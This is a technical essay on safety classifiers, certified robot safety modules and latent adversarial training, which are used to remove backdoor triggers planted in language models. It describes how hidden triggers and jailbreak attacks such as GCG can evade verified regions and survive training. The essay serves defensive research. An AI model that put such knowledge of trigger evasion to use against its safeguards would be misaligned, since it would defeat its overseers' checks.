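The guardrail study by Kezins and colleagues reaches a model with eight billion parameters by skipping all its blocks. The researchers built their classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each runs the text through the language model, takes the final activation x, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

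A classifier flags text that scores above a threshold. To verify a classifier, the researchers recorded its activations on 10,000 harmful prompts, fitted a rotated box around them, and asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

The answer takes a single calculation. Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box is at the point where w·x is smallest. Each coordinate contributes separately, so it takes its lower limit lᵢ if its weight is positive and its upper limit uᵢ if its weight is negative:

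$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)$$

For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The worst point is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73. A threshold of 0.48 flags everything in this box, while a threshold of 0.8 misses the worst point. The calculation is exact for the box, so any looseness comes from the choice of box.

Kezins and colleagues also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of similar activations. For all three models, every configuration contained at least one point that the classifier would let through. They conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over the region of harmful content.

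That conclusion is correct, but the boxes add little to it. Some of the harmful prompts used to build them already scored far below the threshold, so any region that contains those prompts must fail, however tightly it fits. Kezins and colleagues present the low scores as confirmation that the failures are real and not just artefacts of the boxes. But running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same failures without any verification. (With several boxes, the argument holds only if one of them contains such a prompt, because the clustering method can leave outliers out.)

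Learning anything about looseness would require removing the misclassified prompts, refitting the boxes and repeating the calculation. The boxes would probably still fail. The most extreme of 10,000 normally distributed values typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the sides of the box are about that far from its centre. At the worst corner, every coordinate is at its limit. If the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation varied independently, with the same spread and equally large weights, this would lower the score's input z by about 3.9 × √4096, or 250, standard deviations of z. In a real model, a few directions carry most of the variation and the figure would be smaller, but the corner would still be far from any activation a prompt produces.

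The box is too large in directions that prompts never use, yet it also misses most of the activations it should cover. The single Llama box contained only 23% of the activations from new harmful prompts. Using several boxes raised this to at most 28% but lowered the region's precision from 89% to about 64%.

### Replacing the box with a probability distribution

Kezins and colleagues also described the harmful activations with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of a few bell-shaped distributions. If x follows a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·x + b is also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. This gives the exact fraction of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold. The extreme corner that makes the box method fail has almost no probability under the mixture, so it hardly affects the result.

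| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the harmful prompts used to build the regions | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Boxes | Failure found | Failure found | Failure found |
| Share of the Gaussian mixture above the threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmful test prompts flagged | 86% | 85% | 100% |

The certified shares describe the fitted distributions and agree poorly with the tests on real prompts. GPT-2 has the highest share although it was the worst at separating harmful from harmless prompts, and Llama has a lower share although it flagged all 100 harmful test prompts. The thresholds explain some of this, since a lower threshold is easier to exceed. The fit probably matters too, because the researchers treated Llama's coordinates as uncorrelated within each Gaussian. They did so because estimating all the correlations between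 4,096 coordinates would take far more than 10,000 activations.

The BERT results show most clearly how little such a certificate guarantees. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.13 raises the certified share from 55% to 100%, yet at least one of the prompts underlying the distribution scores only 0.070, which is below the threshold. The lower threshold also makes the classifier flag 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

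The study verifies finished classifiers and doesn't train them against the regions. Training only the last layer this way would be easy, because the worst corner can be computed exactly and its score has a simple gradient. But GPT-2's box also contained many activations from harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged the whole box would flag those prompts too. Training the transformer blocks as well would move the activations, so the developer would have to keep fitting new boxes.

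Even a perfect result for the last layer would not cover the layers before it. Suppose a trigger makes the language model represent a harmful prompt as a harmless one. The activation then lies outside the harmful region, and the last layer correctly classifies the activation it receives. The harmful prompt gets through even though the certificate for the region still holds.

### A small module that must be safe for any context

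Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this gap by verifying a small safety module that alone chooses the robot's final action. A large controller reads camera images and instructions and sends the module a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers. The module has two layers of 32 units and also receives readings from simple sensors, such as the distances to nearby obstacles.

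The controller's last operation squeezes every number in the context vector into the range from −1 to 1. The verifier checks rules of the form "if an obstacle is this close, never drive forward" for every context vector in that range. It doesn't have to compute bounds through the controller, because the controller's output stays in that range whatever its weights are. A rule proved this way holds even if the controller outputs the wrong context vector for a scene or contains a hidden trigger.

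The box is a whole-input set, but the safety module stays useful because each rule applies only to certain sensor readings and forbids only certain actions. When the path is clear, the context vector can still determine where the robot goes.

Corsi and colleagues trained the modules with standard methods, not against bounds, and verified them afterwards. In simulation, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the modules' possible inputs by volume, in 23 seconds to 55 minutes. Outside the certified region, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces unsafe ones.

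The simulated robots broke no safety rules with the shield, which replaced at most 1.13% of their actions. In one task, though, the shield lowered the success rate of a controller built on an existing vision-language model from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it.

The certificates are weaker than the worst-case proofs in earlier sections because the verifier relies on random sampling. In simulation, the target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. A hidden trigger can occupy a far smaller share of that volume, as in the 20-bit example.

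The share of the input space that a region occupies also differs from the share of time that a robot spends in it. Corsi and colleagues' bound on the rate of violations gets worse if the robot keeps returning to a small part of the input space, and a controller with a hidden trigger could keep sending the context vector that the sampling missed. An exact verifier might cover the inputs that sampling misses, since the module has only 64 hidden units and Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs.

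A better verifier would not let the design handle more kinds of rules. A distance sensor can detect a nearby wall, but in Corsi and colleagues' example it can't detect that the robot is about to put a glass cup too close to the edge of a table. Only the large controller, which nobody has verified, can recognise that. Most of the behaviour developers want to rule out in a language model, such as deception, also can't be detected with a simple measurement.

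## Comparing with latent adversarial training, which uses no bounds

Latent adversarial training (LAT) works on language models with billions of parameters because it never computes a bound. Its adversary searches for a perturbation δ to add to a recorded activation, where the length of δ is at most a chosen radius ε.

LAT has removed planted triggers that the trainer never saw, so anyone proposing a relaxation has to show that it would do better. But in the clearest successes, the trainer already knew roughly what the hidden behavior was.

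### The objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted adversary, which simply makes the model's ordinary loss as large as possible. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted one, which steers the model toward a particular bad response. Each of their training examples has a prompt x, a harmless response c and a harmful response r. If P<sub>δ</sub> stands for the model's probabilities under the perturbation δ, the adversary minimises

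$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\delta(r\mid x)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(c\mid x)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The first term moves the model toward the harmful response and the second moves it away from the harmless one. Training then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise the same expression with the responses swapped, plus a term for ordinary use:

$$L_{\text{model}}=-\log P_\delta(c\mid x)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(r\mid x)\big)+L_{\text{benign}}$$

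Suppose the model gives the harmless response a probability of 0.9 and the harmful one 0.01. The first two terms of its loss add up to about 0.12. If the adversary finds a δ that changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the sum rises to about 2.5, which gives training a strong gradient even though the model behaved well without the perturbation.

The benign term, which never includes a perturbation, is either the usual loss on good answers to harmless requests or a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities.

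Sheshadri and colleagues search for δ with PGD and usually attack four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit. They perturb activations only at the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different responses.

### Settings and radii

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tuned the layer and radius of LAT for three language models that it had turned into film-review classifiers. The adversary took eight PGD steps and perturbed the last 20 tokens. The paper then attacked the classifiers with GCG, which uses gradients to choose a short string of tokens to append to the text.

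| Model | Layer | Radius | GCG success before and after LAT | Accuracy before and after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 | 97% → 2% | 98% → 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 | 99% → 10% | 100% → 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 | 97% → 14% | 97% → 96% |

These radii do not show that the Qwen adversary was three times as strong as the Pythia one. In a transformer that normalises a copy of the running total before every block and before the output, doubling the token vectors and every block's output would leave the model's answers unchanged but halve the effect of a perturbation of length 1. The meaning of a radius also depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole prompt. Moving each of 20 tokens by 1 is a total movement of √20, or about 4.5.

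Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose it in a principled way.

### Removing triggers without showing them to the trainer

Casper and colleagues ran the stricter test, in which the trainer knew neither the trigger nor the behavior. They planted eight triggers in Llama-2-7b-chat, each a word such as "alpha", followed by a fixed nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 ordinary examples while an adversary perturbed layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning with random perturbations at the same layer and with an adversary that perturbed the token vectors.

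On one set of ordinary data, LAT gave better combinations of ordinary performance and trigger removal than the adversary on token vectors, but on another, with the same eight triggers, it did worse. Each of the three methods, in some runs, made the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentences.

Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on inputs by measuring how much each improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and trigger removal. Their image classifier had eight planted triggers, of which four were small patches and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. LAT's improvement was 68% greater for the patches but only 1.5% greater for the natural features. For a text classifier with eight planted triggers, it was 1.0% greater.

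They chose the layer partly by how robust the resulting models were, which a developer facing an unknown trigger could not measure directly.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their adversary more information. They used five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted triggers that make the model answer harmful requests helpfully. The trainer had no examples of the triggers in use, but had a separate collection of harmful and harmless responses. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. The table gives the average safety score that a reward model assigned to the models' answers, where higher is safer.

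| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

With the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone strengthened the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on prompts that contained a red team's guesses at the triggers. With these prompts, the CalatheaOrnata score was −12.74 after DPO alone and 2.43 after DPO with LAT.

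These are large improvements, but the triggers still seem to have some effect. In the last two columns, adding the trigger lowers the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points even after LAT. Part of this drop may come from the odd text itself, and testing a model that never had a trigger on the same prompts would show how much.

LAT usually lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues say the drop was this small in every case, but they report a fall from 46.4% to 44.1% for GlobalWarmingIsReal! with guessed triggers.

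The experiment does not establish their suggestion that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which adversarial training fails to remove a planted trigger and can even strengthen it. The adversary searched for harmful answers, which were also what the triggers unlocked. LAT may therefore have made the model less willing to give such answers from many internal states without ever reaching the one that the trigger produces. This would also fit the mixed results on nonsense sentences, which a search for harmful answers would not particularly favor. However, the two studies differ in training methods, layers and measures, so other explanations are possible.

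### Later tests and costs

The 2026 studies confirm that LAT can make models much harder to attack, but not that it does so reliably. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with its own method, which adjusts selected features of the activations while the model runs, on four models of two to nine billion parameters. On three models, LAT reached higher peak safety against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the LAT model was markedly worse at ordinary tasks. LAT also had about twice as much training data.

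He and colleagues found that LAT clearly failed on a task in which the model checks a password. GCG fooled the untrained Pythia classifier 92% of the time, and LAT reduced this only to 88%. R2D2, which trains on attack strings found by GCG, reduced it to 4%. The attack added ten tokens to prompts of 12 to 20 tokens, which is a large change relative to the prompt. He and colleagues suggest that LAT in general transfers poorly to attacks of this relative length. One possible reason is that such a long addition moves the activations well outside the ball.

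LAT can also fail when a model can express the same forbidden content in many ways. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, apply LAT to models of seven to nine billion parameters to stop them from repeating private information from their input. An attacker may still get the model to paraphrase the secret, so they add a second model that checks every output and a rewriting step that removes any leaks it detects.

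LAT takes much less computation than searching for attack text. Sheshadri and colleagues count forward and backward passes and find that their full jailbreak defence, which also perturbs token vectors, takes nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. R2D2, which searches for attack text, takes 6,558 times as much. In the tests by He and colleagues, the eight PGD steps took about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They cut the computation per step by an average of 29.6% by searching on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed and by training only a small added module, but GCG's success on the Llama classifier rose from 2% to 15%.

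### A fixed ball and a computed set

The ball is convex, because the midpoint between any two points in it is also in it. This makes PGD easy, since projecting back into a ball only requires shortening δ. But convexity says nothing about which inputs the ball covers. (With several attacked layers, the states that the adversary can reach at the last one need not even form a convex set, because nonlinear layers lie in between.)

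A set is sound only with respect to a stated region of inputs. The LAT ball contains the activation of the prompt at its centre and those of some nearby inputs, but nobody has worked out which inputs. If the earlier layers can increase distances by at most a factor K, a ball of radius ε is sound for all inputs within ε/K of the prompt. A developer could try to prove a value of K, but for a deep transformer the proven value would probably be so large that the region contained no other real text. K would also need recalculating as training changed the earlier layers.

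A ball can be sound if its size comes from a calculation, as with the ball of radius √d that contains every normalised activation.

| | Ball in LAT | Computed relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| What sets its size | A tuned radius | A stated input region and the weights of the earlier layers |
| What it is guaranteed to contain | The recorded activation | The activation of every input in the region |
| Whether it contains the trigger's state | Only if the radius happens to reach that far | Always, if the region includes an input with the trigger |
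| Unreachable states | Almost every point, but none further than ε from a real activation | Almost every point, at distances that usually grow with depth |
| Cost of training | Nine times refusal training in the defence of Sheshadri and colleagues | From 2 to 46 times an ordinary step for image classifiers |
| Size of models trained | Up to nine billion parameters | Up to 1.8 million hidden neurons |

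In the 20-bit trigger network, the radius a ball needs to contain the triggering state depends on the layer. A random input mismatches the secret pattern in about ten places, so the matching state at the first layer is about √10 (3.2) away. One layer later, the trigger neuron only has to move from 0 to 0.5, so a radius of 1 is enough. A ball of radius 4 at the first layer would contain the matching state, but PGD would almost certainly miss it, as it does when searching a sound set.

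Computing a box avoids the need to guess a suitable radius, but the box may reach further than the ball. If each of 4,096 coordinates can move by 0.05, the box's corners are 3.2 from its centre.

Tighter sets take more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens in a model of width 4,096, a zonotope that lets every coordinate vary separately starts with 409,600 noise terms. Once attention has mixed the tokens, carrying these terms through a linear layer takes a few hundred thousand times as much computation as an ordinary pass through that layer. A verifier can merge noise terms to reduce the computation, but this makes the set looser. PGD in a ball needs only a forward and a backward pass per step.

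### What would justify the cost

A computed set could preserve only slightly more ability than LAT does. In the trigger tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT mostly lowered MMLU scores by less than a point, so even a set with no harmful unreachable states could recover only about that much. The loss from LAT may be larger on other tasks and models, such as the Llama model that Assogba and colleagues tested.

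Some evidence suggests that changing the shape of the ball makes only a modest difference. Casper and colleagues saw no clear effect when they allowed larger perturbations to neurons that vary more on real data. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, which is a little like using the fitted box.

When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, they stretched the ball to match how activations vary. With the ordinary ball, LAT reduced a measure of the model's familiarity with the books in Spanish from 0.038 to 0.012, and MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. With the stretched ball, familiarity fell only from 0.043 to 0.035, but MMLU rose from 43.2% to 44.0%. The stretched version also trained only small added matrices, so the ball's shape may not have caused the difference. Neither reshaped ball was sound for any larger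 region of inputs.

A better argument for a computed set is that it might include trigger states that the ball misses. Anyone who plants a trigger can measure how far its state lies from the nearest recorded activation, but neither of the two trigger studies reports this distance. If a ball of modest radius usually includes the state, soundness adds little to the search. If the state is usually farther away, training against a ball large enough to include it may damage the model. A computed set could then help by extending only in directions that inputs can produce, but it would have to be much tighter than current bounds for deep transformers.

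A computed set could also provide an upper bound on the loss, which would cover bad states that no gradient leads to.

### A fair experiment

A direct comparison would give two adversaries the same model, prompts and planted triggers, and change only the set that each may search. It could run as follows:

1. One team plants two kinds of trigger in a small transformer. Some unlock harmful answers, and others produce arbitrary sentences that a trainer would not think to look for. The team keeps the triggers secret.
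2. A second team trains copies of the model with LAT, using a ball around each recorded activation at one layer.
3. It trains other copies with the same loss and number of PGD steps, but confines the adversary to a zonotope or box that it has computed at that layer from a stated region of inputs. The region must include some inputs with the triggers, which the first team can check without revealing them.
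4. It repeats both kinds of training with many radii and many input regions, and chooses the final settings without access to the trigger tests.
5. The first team measures how much each trigger still changes the model's behavior, and how much ability the model has lost on ordinary tasks.
6. It also checks whether each set contained the trigger's state.

Comparing a single ball with a single computed set would mostly test which size was better chosen, so the results should be a trade-off curve for each method. The last step helps to explain the curves. If a set contained the trigger's state but the trigger still worked after training, the search or the training failed. If the trigger stopped working although its state was outside the set, training generalised beyond the states it visited, and coverage matters less than is assumed in the argument for sound sets. Further copies trained with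 random perturbations would show how much of the effect comes from the adversary, and copies trained against an upper bound would show whether the search is the weak point.

The computed sets restrict this experiment to a shallow transformer or to the first block or two of a larger one. A simpler version, which could run on a seven-billion-parameter model now, would let the adversary replace one block's normalised input with any point in the ball of radius √d. This set is sound for every prompt and requires no computation. The residual stream would still carry the original prompt past the block, so the model could use it to answer. But the set covers only the chosen block's input, and later blocks might detect the trigger by another route.

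Some of the materials for a larger test already exist. *LLM LAT* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues) lists four public Llama-2-7B models from which LAT has removed planted triggers. None of the LAT studies above compares searching inside a ball with searching inside a computed set. COLT and TAPS search inside computed sets, but their published tests involve small changes to images and no planted triggers. Someone may have run the comparison elsewhere, but no result is widely known.
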